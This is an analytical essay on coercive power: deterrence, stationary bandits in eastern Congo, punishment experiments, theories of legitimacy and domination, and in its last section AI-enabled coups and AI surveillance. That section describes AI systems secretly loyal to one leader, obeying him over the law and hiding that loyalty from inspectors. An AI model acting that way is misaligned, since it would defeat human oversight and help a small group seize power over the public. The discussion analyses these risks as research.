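But more than 75 years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence about the risk than it seems. If the probability of such a war had been 1% every year, the chance of getting through 75 years without one would have been about 47%. At 3% a year, it would still have been about 10%. The record therefore counts against a very high annual risk but is compatible with one too high to accept for long. At 1% a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 300 years is only about 5%.

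It is hard to know how much nuclear weapons contributed to the peace between great powers after 1945. Memories of two world wars, lasting alliances and growing trade may also have helped. Nuclear states still fought wars against countries that could not retaliate in kind.

Deterrence that prevents most wars can still reduce welfare if it makes the remaining ones much worse. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the chance of a major war is 2% a year and the war does 1 unit of harm. With nuclear weapons, the chance falls to 0.5% but the harm rises to 10 units. Deterrence then prevents three out of four wars, but expected harm rises from 0.02 to 0.05 units a year. Deterrence lowers expected harm only if it reduces the frequency of war by a larger factor than it increases the harm per war.

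The prospect of retaliation cannot discourage an accidental attack. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported that American missiles were approaching. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. Governments that want their threats to be believed have reason to keep weapons ready for quick use, but this leaves less time to discover that an alarm is false.

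Deterrence also depends on the target's ability to strike back after an attack. If whoever attacks first can destroy the other side's weapons, growth in both sides' coercive ability gives each a reason to attack first. The target must also be able to identify the attacker in order to punish it.

Defence avoids some of these problems. Instead of buying the means to wreck Ann's shop, Ben could spend 2 on shutters that make her threat harmless. They would again split the 10 equally, leaving him with 3 after paying for the shutters. But if bargaining failed, he would lose only the price of the shutters, whereas two armed shopkeepers would lose 17 each. So the kind of ability that grows matters, even when the effect on the terms of agreement is the same.

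### Roving and stationary bandits

When only one side becomes stronger, there is no arms race and nobody to deter it, but it may still restrain itself so that there is something left to take. The American economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He begins with roving bandits, who steal what they find and move on. Because people expect to lose whatever they produce, they produce little, and the bandits find little to steal. Both the people and a bandit can be better off if he becomes what Olson calls a stationary bandit, who settles down, keeps the others out and turns theft into regular taxation.

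Suppose a village produces 100(1 − t) when bandits take a share t of its output. It produces 100 if they take nothing and 0 if they take everything. A single ruler who takes the share t receives 100t(1 − t). This is largest when t is 1/2, so he takes 25 from an output of 50 and leaves the villagers the other 25.

Now suppose nine bandits prey on the same village. A bandit who takes more keeps the gain himself, but the fall in production hurts all nine. If each does the best he can given what the others take, each takes a tenth of the output. The village then produces only 10, each bandit gets 1, and the villagers keep 1. A bandit who drove off the other eight and became a ruler would raise both his own income and the villagers' from 1 to 25.

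Olson says that such a ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his territory, which leads him to keep order and provide other public goods that raise production. A dam that adds 10 to output would bring the ruler in the example 5 in tax, so he will build it if it costs him 4. He won't build it if it costs 6, although the village as a whole would gain. His interest in the village is much greater than a roving bandit's but less than the villagers' own.

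Whether a ruler taxes or confiscates also depends on how long he expects to rule. Olson argues that an autocrat who expects a short tenure gains more by confiscating any asset worth more than the taxes it would yield in that time. If a herd is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in taxes, a ruler who expects to be overthrown within five years will take the herd.

The argument assumes that the villagers can protect themselves only by producing less, which is why taking more than half reduces the ruler's income. A ruler with enough guards to force people to work could ignore that limit, and would then resemble the employer with guns in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model. The argument also assumes that the ruler wants revenue. The economist Tyler Cowen objects in *Are stationary bandits better?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006) that much of Olson's case treats the stationary bandit like a profit-maximiser,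 which Stalin and Mao were not. The objection is serious because a ruler who wants to remake society may destroy a great deal of output without regarding it as a mistake.

### Evidence from eastern Congo

In *On the Origins of the State*, Sánchez de la Sierra (2018) looked for stationary bandits in the east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government had lost control of large areas. Because no official statistics covered these areas, his team spent a week in each of 239 villages reconstructing the history of the village and its mines since 1995. They trained local people to gather recollections and compared these with private interviews in randomly selected households.

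He used two sudden rises in mineral prices. In 2000 demand for coltan, a mineral used in electronics, rose sharply after Sony announced a new games console, and the price went from $90 to $590 a kilogram. Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it out of the mines in sacks, so armed groups could easily tax it. They settled at the mines, set up customs posts and offered protection. The price of gold also rose sharply, after 2006. Because a miner can hide a day's gold, armed groups settled instead in the villages where miners spent their earnings, and charged for permits to work in the mines. In both cases the armed groups settled where they could collect taxes, as Olson's theory would suggest.

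To find out whether villagers benefited, Sánchez de la Sierra combined cattle purchases, weddings and migration into an index of welfare. The index was 0.24 standard deviations higher when a militia controlled a village and 0.32 higher when Congolese army soldiers did, even though these soldiers were running illegal protection rackets. Armed groups that served outside interests brought no clear gain. Since armed groups might choose villages that are doing well, he also used a 2003 peace agreement, after which many groups left for political reasons. By this method, the benefit of militia control was larger, at 0.71 standard deviations, and the main outside group still made no clear difference.

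Sánchez de la Sierra suggests that bandits raise welfare when their goals include the population's well-being. But the benefit came from regional militias, which villagers regarded as legitimate in only 20% of cases. Their own village militias, which they regarded as legitimate in 75% of cases, had no significant effect. He attributes this to the village militias being too weak to protect anyone. A bandit therefore seems to need enough strength to keep others out, but strength was not sufficient, since the outside groups included some of the strongest.

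The comparison is also with life in a war zone without a stationary bandit, not with life under a decent government. Cattle and weddings don't measure fear, and people who had died or fled could not answer the survey.

A stationary bandit who loses his territory but keeps his guns can start raiding the people he used to tax. A later study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka et al., 2024), examines a 2009 operation in which the Congolese army drove the FDLR, a Rwandan armed group, out of villages it had been taxing. The rebels retreated into the surrounding forest. The army was too weak to protect the villages, and the rebels raided them for four to five years. In each targeted village, the yearly probability of kidnapping rose by 24 percentage points, of plunder by 10 and of rape by 18.

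The rebels avoided villages where the army was present and used informants to find out what was worth stealing, which suggests that revenge does not explain these attacks. Villagers now paid about $10,600 a year per village in tax instead of $17,900, but the money went informally to state officers. One villager explained that armed groups without lasting control of a village prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save". So a policy that weakens a coercer can harm his victims if it shortens his time horizon without disarming him.

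The negotiated peace agreement of 2003 expanded the state's control and did not lead to more violence in the affected villages in the short or medium term. But Henn and colleagues present evidence that it encouraged new armed groups to form, because rebellion had proved to be a way to get positions in the state and army.

### When growth transfers, wastes or protects value

Growth in coercive ability comes closest to a pure transfer when only one side gains it, the goods already exist and everybody can see who would win, as in the jungle model. The weaker side then has no reason to spend money on weapons. Total welfare can still fall, as it did when Dora took the house on the hill, and anyone who expects further transfers will produce less.

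Waste is greatest between rivals who can match each other, particularly if force is decisive enough to make a small lead valuable. The cancellation argument also seems strongest for these rivals, because neither side gets better terms than before. The argument is therefore right about how value is divided but can be badly wrong about the total, unless the new abilities require few resources and both sides are very unlikely to use them.

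Someone with a monopoly of force will protect the people under his control only if he expects to stay, gets a share of what they produce later and can keep other predators away. They must also be able to work less or leave if he takes too much. Even then, in Olson's model he takes 25 from the village because he wants revenue, although he could protect it for less.

These effects can follow one another in the same place. In 2000, the share of Congolese coltan districts that suffered an attack rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold districts, as armed groups fought over mines that had become more valuable. The winners then taxed the miners and protected them from other armed groups. Counting only the years after a group had taken control would leave out what the villagers lost during the fighting.

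## When force supports cooperation and when it is illegitimate

A Congolese militia that guards a mine may leave the miners better off, but nobody asked them whether they wanted its protection. People might ask for such a power over themselves even with no bandits nearby because, as Hobbes argued, nobody can safely go first in carrying out a contract that nobody enforces.

Suppose the owner of the tool and its buyer trade by post again, with the buyer paying first. Once his 7 has arrived, she gains 3 overall by sending the tool and 7 by keeping it. He can work this out, so he never pays, and each misses a gain of 3. Now suppose a court punishes sellers who keep both the tool and the money. If it catches her with probability q and imposes a penalty of F when it does, she can expect 7 − qF from cheating, so she does better by sending the tool if qF is greater than 4. The penalty must therefore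 be greater than 4 if the court catches every cheat, and greater than 8 if it catches half.

She benefits from the penalty even though it makes cheating worse for her. She gains 3 with the court and nothing without it, and she never pays the penalty. She would pay up to 3 to have the court threaten her, whereas the robbery victim would pay to be rid of the gunman's threat. The sale is still voluntary, although force backs it, because the court punishes only people who break a promise they could have declined to make.

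This reasoning applies only to agreements that deserve enforcing. A court that followed Hobbes and upheld agreements extorted by fear would add its own force to the gunman's. The reasoning also assumes that the court punishes only cheats, but an official strong enough to take 8 from a dishonest seller can also take it from an honest one. John Locke, writing a generation after Hobbes, worried about this more than Hobbes did. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on coercion, he thought sovereigns could oppress people more effectively than individuals living without a government could, because sovereigns can organise force.

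### Promises, fines and both together

Hobbes also wrote that covenants without the sword are only words. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested this in the laboratory. Their participants shared a resource that worked like a fishing ground, where each user gains by taking more than is good for the group. In each round, they divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less per token as the group put more into it.

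*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) summarises the results of this research. The table shows what players with 25 tokens a round earned on average, as a share of the most they could have earned. It leaves out what they spent on fining each other.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum return |
|---|---|
| Invest in silence | −3% |
| Talk before every round | 62% |
| Fine each other without talking | 39% |
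| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% |
| Agree on a plan and their own fines | 93% |

Talking helped a great deal, even though nobody could enforce the players' promises. Players broke their agreements 13% of the time. In a version with 10 tokens a round, where cheating was less tempting, that fell to 5%, and they earned close to the maximum. When players learned that somebody had cheated, they scolded the cheater without knowing who it was, and that was often enough to curb the cheating. Hobbes therefore underestimated how much talk can achieve without enforcement, at least in small groups whose members meet face to face.

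Ostrom found that when players could fine each other but not talk, the fines and the fees for imposing them cancelled out the whole gain. Some fined players also took revenge on the players who had taken least from the shared resource, whom they suspected of fining them. Combining one conversation with fines did much better, reaching 69% of the maximum after all costs.

The best results came from groups that wrote their own rules. Ostrom and her colleagues invited back people who had already played and let them decide whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups adopted a plan with fines, and their members broke it only 4% of the time. The two groups without fines earned 56% of the maximum, and their members broke their word 42% of the time. But six groups is a very small sample, and the four that agreed on fines may have been more cooperative to begin with.

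### People who punish at their own expense

Players in these experiments stayed in the same group, so anyone who fined a cheat might hope to benefit if he behaved better later. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people would punish without that hope. They gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens a round. Players could keep their tokens or contribute them to a project that paid every member 0.4 for each token contributed. Each contributed token therefore earned the group 1.6 but returned only 0.4 to its contributor.

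If all four contribute everything, each gets 32 tokens. If one of them keeps his 20, he gets 44 and the others get 24. In half of the rounds, players then saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point reduced its target's income from that round by a tenth, and a single point cost the punisher 1 token. If each of the three contributors gives the free rider one point, he is left with 30.8, less than the 32 he would have had by contributing. But the punishers end up with 23 instead of 24, so people who care only about money and will never meet him again have no reason to punish.

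Many participants did punish others. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the last round. With punishment, contributions averaged between 50% and 95% of what people had, depending on the version of the experiment. In groups that stayed together, 82.5% of members contributed everything in the last round, when punishing could no longer influence anyone's future behaviour. Participants also punished in groups whose members changed every round.

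Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger, which makes a threat credible when calculation would not. They mention an American motorist who was shot dead during the 1979 oil crisis for pushing into a queue at a petrol station. The shooting shows that people will punish cheats even when they will suffer greatly for it. Because nobody had decided that queue-jumping deserved death, it is also a good reason not to leave punishment to whoever is angriest.

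People can also get angry at those who cooperate. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008), by Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter, reports a similar game played by 1,120 participants in 16 cities. In every city, some participants punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had themselves. This was rare in Boston and Melbourne but common in Athens and Muscat. When punishment was possible, average contributions ranged from fewer than 6 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston.

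Herrmann and his colleagues found more punishment of cooperators in places where surveys recorded weaker norms against cheating the public and less confidence in the rule of law. They compared only 16 groups of students, so they could not establish what caused the difference. But participants in every city had the same power to punish, and they cooperated almost fully in some cities and little in others. Whether the power to punish supports cooperation therefore depends on what people use it for.

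### Who should hold the power to punish

One remedy is to give the power to punish to fewer people. *Building the Leviathan* (Gross, Méder and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which participants could transfer this power to someone else. Punishment by equals failed to stop free riding, but groups that could transfer power sustained cooperation. People who contributed but did not want to punish gave their power to others who were willing to punish for the group's benefit. Hobbes imagined a similar transfer, except that his subjects could not take their power back whenever they liked.

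A group may also end up with an enforcer without choosing one. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, made some group members better able to punish than others. Without discussing it, participants left the punishing to the strongest member, even when it cost that person more than they gained. Diekmann and Przepiorka suggest that central punishment could have begun this way. If so, the strongest were punishing others before they had any right to.

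People seem to cooperate more under an enforcer they have chosen. In *Centralized Sanctioning and Legitimate Authority Promote Cooperation in Humans* (2011), Delia Baldassarri and Guy Grossman tested this with 1,543 farmers from 50 producer cooperatives in Uganda. The farmers played a public goods game with and without a monitor who could fine group members. Some groups elected their monitor, and others had one chosen by lottery. Farmers contributed more when a monitor could fine them, and more still when their group had elected the monitor.

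The elected monitors had the same formal powers as the other monitors, so the powers alone cannot explain the difference. An election gives the winner a claim to authority, but it may also pick someone the voters already know to be fair. The farmers came from real cooperatives and knew each other, which makes the result more relevant to village life than one from a game among strangers, but also makes it more plausible that they chose monitors they knew to be fair.

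*Strike one hundred to educate one*, a study of collective punishment, describes a similar pattern in earlier research. Punishment by equals generally worked better than punishment by a central authority, but the result reversed when group members had elected the authority.

Penalties are also less likely to increase cooperation when the enforcer profits from them. *Punishment*, a review, collects cases in which the person who judges an offence benefits from the penalty. For example, Inuit shamans who settled disputes would often tell a woman to atone by having sex with them. The review predicts that such authorities will do hardly better than ordinary people punishing each other, and cites a supporting experiment in Liberia. In that experiment, leaders' punishments increased cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee for the job, but not when they profited from the punishment itself.

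None of this proves that enforcement needs consent. In *The Hard Problem of Cooperation*, Eriksson and Strimling (2012) sorted participants by how much they contributed in a public goods game, then put the uncooperative ones together under a system of rules, monitoring and fines. When the researchers imposed the system and set high fines, these participants mostly obeyed and contributed a lot. A similar group that could vote on the rules did not achieve high cooperation. People who most need an enforcer may therefore be the least likely to choose one.

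Field studies suggest the opposite. *Popular information*, a summary of Ostrom's work published by the Nobel Prize organisation, reports that people break rules more often when outsiders or powerful insiders impose them. Ostrom describes a study of more than 100 irrigation systems in Nepal, where channels made of mud, rock and sticks produced better harvests than agency-run national systems with concrete and iron headworks. In several countries, governments nationalised forests that local people had managed, then lacked the staff to guard them. The old rules no longer had legal force and nobody enforced the new ones, so anyone could cut down the trees.

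These findings are compatible because the enforcers differ. Eriksson and Strimling imposed rules that were good for the group, monitored everyone at no cost, and had no wish to keep the fines. A forestry ministry may not know which trees can be cut without harm, cannot watch them all, and may employ officials who sell permits. One purpose of requiring consent is to protect people from such enforcers, so it adds less when the enforcer is already honest and well informed.

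### Authority, limits and accountability

A government can be effective without having any right to rule. Force is legitimate when someone has authorised its user, there are limits on what the user may do, and others can hold the user to those limits.

A police officer fines a driver 50 for speeding. The law authorises her to do this, fixes the amount, and lets the driver appeal to a judge who can cancel the fine and discipline her. If a neighbour stopped the same driver at gunpoint and took 50 for the town's road fund, the amount would be right but nobody would have authorised him. If the officer took 200 and pocketed 150, she would have authority but would have exceeded its limits. If the law set the fine at 50 but every judge refused to hear complaints against the police, the limit would not constrain the police in practice.

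People also call force "legitimate" when those subject to it believe it is rightful. Most Congolese villagers regarded their own village militias as legitimate, though those militias had no measurable effect on welfare. The Ugandan experiment measured how people responded to an elected monitor, not whether the election gave him a right to fine them. Belief in legitimacy matters because willing people are easier to govern, but propaganda can create this belief, so it does not prove that anyone has a right to use force.

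Philosophers have offered three main sources for such a right. One is consent. Locke thought that a ruler's power rests on the agreement of the governed, and that people could not reasonably give it to someone under no restraint. But hardly anyone has agreed to be governed. A common reply is that people consent by staying in the country. David Hume ridiculed this in 1748 by comparing such a person to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who supposedly consents to the captain's authority because he could jump into the sea. In bargaining terms, the man's outside option is so bad that he would stay whether or not he agreed.

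Immanuel Kant avoided the difficulty by not requiring actual agreement. He argued that without public courts, people who disagree about their rights have no judge whose ruling binds them all, so each may force the others to join a state. This justifies having some state, but it doesn't establish which of two rival governments is entitled to rule.

On a second account, the right to rule comes from a fair procedure. People disagree about what a government should do, and voting gives each of them an equal say. A citizen who loses a vote can accept that the majority didn't treat her opinion as less important than anyone else's. Thomas Christiano defends a version of this view in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008).

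On the third account, legitimacy depends on results. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its instructions than by judging for themselves. A driver who wants to avoid accidents, for example, does better by obeying traffic lights than by guessing at every junction. A government may therefore have legitimate authority over traffic but not over whom people marry.

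### A good usurper and a harmful elected government

The three accounts give different answers in two imaginary cases. In the first, a general overthrows an elected but incompetent government. He dismisses corrupt judges and builds clinics, and child deaths fall by half. He leaves his critics alone. In the second, a party wins a fair election with 60% of the vote. It then follows the proper procedure to pass a law transferring a minority's farms to its own supporters, and the police evict the farmers.

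Nobody consented to the general's rule. He could hold a referendum, but people may vote for him because they fear what his army will do if he loses. He also fails the procedural test. On the third account, he may well have authority to run the clinics, since people will be healthier if they follow his rules on vaccination and clean water.

The second case is harder for the first two accounts. The farmers took part in the election and may have accepted that they would sometimes lose, so a simple theory of consent or procedure seems to imply that the police have the right to evict them. Locke could reply that the farmers never gave anyone unlimited power over their property. Christiano argues that a democracy's authority ends when it violates the equality that justifies it, and a law that robs one group to benefit another plausibly does so. These replies are sensible, but both judge what the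 government does as well as how it came to power.

The evictions are clearly wrong under the results account. Its weakness is that judging the general depends on results nobody has seen yet. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that he or a successor turns cruel. After 20 years, the chance that the country still has a decent ruler is only about 36%, and nobody can vote out a cruel one. A defender of the general must therefore compare the clinics with both that risk and the government he replaced. Elections reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a majority may like a cruel policy.

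It is better to ask separately who may hold power and what they may do with it. The general lacks authorisation and accountability even while he governs well. The elected party has authority to govern, but it exceeds the limits of that authority when it takes the farms. A working court would stop it, and if no court could, the party would lack accountability too. Dafoe and colleagues were right to list harms and illegitimate force separately, because the general's illegitimate rule may do little harm, while a legitimate government can do great harm by starting an unwise war.

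### Why greater capability invites abuse

Dafoe and colleagues worry that improvements in coercive ability will expose society to more illegitimate force. One argument for this compares what a ruler gains from abusing power with what he risks. Suppose a president considers cancelling an election. If he succeeds, he gains G. If he fails, he loses L, because he goes to prison. When he cares only about this, and succeeds with probability p, he will go ahead if

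pG > (1 − p)L.

If he gains 10 by succeeding and loses 40 by failing, he needs a chance of success above 80% to expect a net gain. Greater coercive capability can change this calculation in three ways.

New methods of surveillance can make abuse more rewarding. If they let the president's officials find money that people used to hide, he can take more of it once he is free of voters. If his gain rose from 10 to 20, he would need only about a 67% chance of success for the attempt to be worthwhile.

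Greater coercive capability can also discourage resistance. Suppose the police can arrest 1,000 people a day. In a crowd of 100,000, each protester has a 1% chance of arrest, and many may accept that risk. If the police learn to identify and arrest 50,000 a day, the chance rises to 50%. Some people will then stay at home, and the smaller crowd raises the chance of arrest for everyone who still comes.

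Finally, it can reduce the number of people whose obedience the president needs. He cannot seize ballot boxes, guard ministries and arrest judges by himself. Suppose he orders n people to do these things, each refuses independently with probability 0.1, and a single refusal ruins the plan. The chance that all n obey is 0.9ⁿ.

| People who must obey | Chance that all of them do |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
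| 3 | 73% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

With the original gain of 10, the president would act only if he needed no more than two people. With a gain of 20, he would act even if he needed three. The first and third effects therefore reinforce each other, because a larger gain makes a larger conspiracy worth the risk, while better equipment reduces the number of people he needs.

The argument depends on who gains the new capability. Courts and parliaments can also become stronger, and phone cameras help citizens record what the police do. If a president who fails is sure to go to prison for life, L may be so large that a better-equipped police force doesn't tempt him. The argument is most worrying when a president's ability to coerce grows faster than other people's ability to stop or punish him.

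### Why enforcers do not decide alone

Large-scale abuse has happened in history, although the calculation with 50 people makes it look almost impossible. The calculation assumes that enforcers decide independently, but real enforcers hear the same news, come from the same regions, and fear the same punishment for disobeying. In an extreme case, each person would still have a 10% chance of refusing, but they would either all refuse or all obey, so all 50 would obey 90% of the time.

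Each of them also has to guess what the rest will do. A soldier who refuses an order alone may be shot, but he may become a hero if his whole regiment refuses with him. During the coup attempt in Moscow in August 1991, the KGB's elite Alpha unit did not carry out the plan to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers knew that other units were also hesitating, and they might have attacked if they had expected the others to. The coup collapsed within three days.

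One refusal usually doesn't ruin a plan, either. If the president gives the order to 50 people but needs only 40 of them, he succeeds about 99% of the time, even if they decide independently. Rulers can therefore protect themselves against disobedience by hiring more enforcers than they need, as long as they can pay and control them. The number of people who must obey still matters, but so does how easily a ruler can replace those who refuse.

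Rulers who depend on armed people also become vulnerable to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik argues that a dictator who faces mass opposition may have no one to turn to except the army. Soldiers need weapons, money and organisation to put down an uprising, and they can also use these against him. They know he needs them, so they can demand a larger budget, control over promotions, or a say in policy.

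Svolik expects soldiers to intervene openly most often when the threat from the population is moderate. If the threat is small, the dictator can keep the army weak. If it is very large, he has to give the soldiers so much that they get what they want without a coup. In between, the two sides bargain over how much he will concede, and each may misjudge how far it can push the other. Svolik's figures also suggest that insiders are more dangerous to a dictator than the public is. Of 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008, insiders removed about two-thirds in coups, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth.

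The need for willing enforcers restrains rulers, but it may not help the public much. An army that can refuse to shoot protesters can also sell its obedience or take power itself. The restraint protects the public only if the enforcers share some of the public's interests or fear that courts will later punish them. If a ruler needs fewer soldiers, for instance because machines do part of their work, the army as a whole loses leverage, though the remaining soldiers may gain some if they are hard to replace.

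### Power that its holder does not use

The good general harms nobody, at least for now. Philosophers disagree about whether his subjects have already lost something simply because he could.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit argues that they have. In *Republicanism* (1997), he describes freedom as the absence of domination, where domination means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere. His central example is a slave whose kind master never beats him or orders him about, but could do so at any time without answering to anyone. If freedom only required that nobody interfere, the slave would be free for as long as the master stayed kind. Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong, because the slave lives by his master's permission.

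Domination also changes how people behave. A slave watches his master's mood, flatters him, and keeps unwelcome opinions to himself. A visitor who saw no beatings might conclude that the two got on well. Legal protections that the master cannot change would improve the position of even a kind master's slave, because the slave could then speak frankly.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer replied in separate essays in *Republicanism and Political Theory* (2008). They accept that most slaves of kind masters are unfree, but think a theory of interference can explain why. On their view, a person's freedom depends on which *combinations* of actions are open to them. If a master would beat his slave for failing to flatter him, the slave can flatter him and go for a walk, but cannot stop flattering him and go for a walk, even if nobody has touched him. The more probable the interference, the more freedom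 he loses, and if there were no chance of it, he would lose none.

Kramer illustrates this with a gentle giant who lives near a village. The giant is strong enough to rule the villagers but prefers to be left alone. Kramer finds it odd to call the villagers unfree because of a power that the giant will almost certainly never use. Anderson's account of coercion includes a similar figure, a large man who promises not to use his size.

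Pettit's supporters can answer that the villagers depend on the giant's character, which might change, leaving them no recourse. But this answer relies on possible future interference, so it seems to make probability important. Thomas Simpson raises a related objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Any sufficiently large group of citizens could band together and abolish whatever laws protect the rest. If the mere possibility of unchecked power removes freedom, nobody has ever been free. But if such a group doesn't count because it is unlikely to form, probability matters in Pettit's theory too.

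This is a strong objection to treating unused power as a harm however unlikely its use may be. It is weaker against Pettit's description of the slave's life. The villagers cannot know the giant's intentions, so some of them will build stronger doors, avoid his part of the hills, or send him gifts. These precautions burden the villagers even if the giant never leaves home, and the burden would be smaller if he could prove that he was harmless. Carter and Kramer can count this burden because it results from what the villagers believe he might do.

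When judging welfare, the two sides therefore disagree mainly about a case that hardly ever occurs, in which interference is impossible in practice and everyone knows it. It is hard to say what the villagers' lives lack in that case, although some people may value equal standing for its own sake. In ordinary cases, giving people the means to challenge or remove a powerful person makes interference less likely and flattery less necessary. On either view, the general's subjects would gain if he submitted to an independent court, even if the court never had to rule against him.

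## AI and the coercive power of governments, companies and small groups

A president who wants to cancel an election needs people to seize the ballot boxes and guard the ministries, and some of them may refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could do much of this work instead. A very small group, or even one person, might then take over a state, including an established democracy.

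They have in mind AI systems that outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. AI was far less capable than this when they wrote in April 2025. They argue that such systems would make seizing power possible in new ways, but make no claim about how many leaders would want to do it.

Davidson and his co-authors estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of such systems, if AI becomes as efficient as the human brain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain performs. A coup may also need little force. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Both coups succeeded because nobody with more force stopped them.

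### Systems loyal to one leader

Soldiers can refuse to surround a parliament, and officials can leak an illegal order or resign. Machines that obey one leader would remove this restraint, because the leader would no longer need the cooperation of soldiers or officials. This could happen only if the machines could do the work without human help, an army or government already used enough of them, and they followed the leader even when his orders conflicted with the law.

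Davidson and colleagues describe how the last condition could come about without anyone planning a coup. During a crisis with a rival power, an army hurriedly buys robots to replace some of its soldiers. The head of state is the army's lawful commander, so he insists that the robots obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody specifies which comes first. In a constitutional crisis, when courts and ministers disagree about what the law is, the robots might obey him. He could also give them false information about what is happening.

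Soldiers may disagree about an order, but copies of one AI system will probably all respond to it in the same way. The design of that system therefore matters as much as the loyalty of a whole regiment. If the developers design it well, every copy will refuse an illegal order, even when human soldiers would obey out of fear.

Machines could also help a ruler stay in power after a coup. A general strike would put less pressure on him if machines could run the ports and power stations. He would also have less need to buy the army's support. Svolik thinks that relying on the army makes dictators vulnerable to their own soldiers. But the ruler would still depend on whoever repairs and updates the machines, so some of the army's leverage might pass to engineers and suppliers.

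### Hidden loyalties

An AI system could also appear to serve an army or a ministry while secretly serving someone else. This would remove a restraint on coercion, because other people could not see whose orders the enforcers would follow, or remove those enforcers in time. To succeed, the hidden loyalty would have to survive later training, work reliably in unfamiliar situations and escape inspectors' notice.

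Davidson and colleagues think the head of a leading AI company is the person most likely to make AI systems secretly loyal to themselves, especially if AI has replaced most of the company's researchers, because fewer people would then be able to notice. These systems could pass the loyalty on to other systems they help build, including some that an army later buys.

Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and his co-authors call this deception basic and easy to discover. They also cite an experiment in which several teams examined a model with a hidden objective. Teams that could study its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. This suggests that inspectors need to see how a system was made. The experiment doesn't show that they could find a loyalty hidden by a much more capable system, although detection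 methods may improve too.

### Exclusive access to strong capabilities

The third danger is that someone with sole control of much better AI than everyone else has could use it to hack into government systems, design weapons in secret or find legal ways to weaken the courts, even if no army uses AI. Exclusive access would remove two restraints on this kind of work. Until now, it has required large numbers of experts who might report it, and opponents could hire experts of their own.

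For this to happen, one AI project must get far ahead of the others, and a few people within it must control what it does. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading projects, and think governments might merge the remaining ones for security. AI that automates AI research could also turn a short lead into a large one. They cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that software improvements alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months after full automation. A company four months ahead might then have an advantage comparable to the gap between GPT-2, an early language model, and ChatGPT.

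Some of the figures Davidson and his co-authors give suggest that advanced AI could spread rather than become concentrated. The cost of developing the most advanced models was rising by a factor of about 2.5 each year, but the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance was falling by a factor of about 3. Others could therefore often copy a leading model's abilities a year or two later. More than twenty groups had trained very expensive models since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Davidson and his co-authors think the pressures towards concentration are stronger, but this depends heavily on how much automation speeds up research, because a two-year delay could be decisive if progress is fast but would hardly matter if it is slow.

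The three dangers can reinforce one another. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it which of the army's machines would obey him in a coup. Coup plotters have always had to guess which people would obey them, and risked being killed if they guessed wrong.

### Surveillance and repression without a coup

Governments already use much weaker AI to control people. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more facial recognition after local political unrest. People are more likely to protest in good weather, but good weather had a smaller effect on unrest where the authorities had already bought more facial recognition. This suggests that the technology helped to suppress protest, although those authorities may also have tightened other kinds of policing at the same time. Fewer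 protests also do not mean that people had fewer complaints.

This evidence comes from one authoritarian country in the 2010s. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in countries with very different governments. It follows each system through ten stages, from the idea to its current state, and looks for features that make authoritarian practices easier. It uses audits, procurement notices, leaked material, news investigations and other public sources, most of them examined in July and August 2025.

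| System | Where | Official purpose | What the comparison reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States | Reading number plates for police and private customers | Police often give vague reasons for searches, so audits achieve little |
| Facial-recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Officers have wide discretion, and procedures vary |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
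| Lavender | Gaza | Identifying militants for the Israeli army | About 10% of identifications were wrong |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China | Identifying security threats | It combines medical, location and communications data to single out Uyghurs |
| Sfera | Moscow | Paying metro fares by facial recognition | By 2022 it had led to the detention of 141 people over protests |

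Sania and colleagues expected these features to differ strongly between democracies and autocracies, but found no clear pattern. Several systems combined data that people had provided for other reasons. Moscow's fare system, for example, helped police arrest former protesters just before public holidays, when no protest had begun.

The comparison also shows that repression does not require very capable AI. The Xinjiang platform uses advanced image recognition to gather information, but simple rules to decide whom to detain. Having a person check the machine's decisions may do little to restrain its use if that person has no time to find a reason to refuse. The Israeli army said that analysts verified whether Lavender's targets met legal criteria, but investigative reports found that some analysts spent only 20 seconds checking that a target was male.

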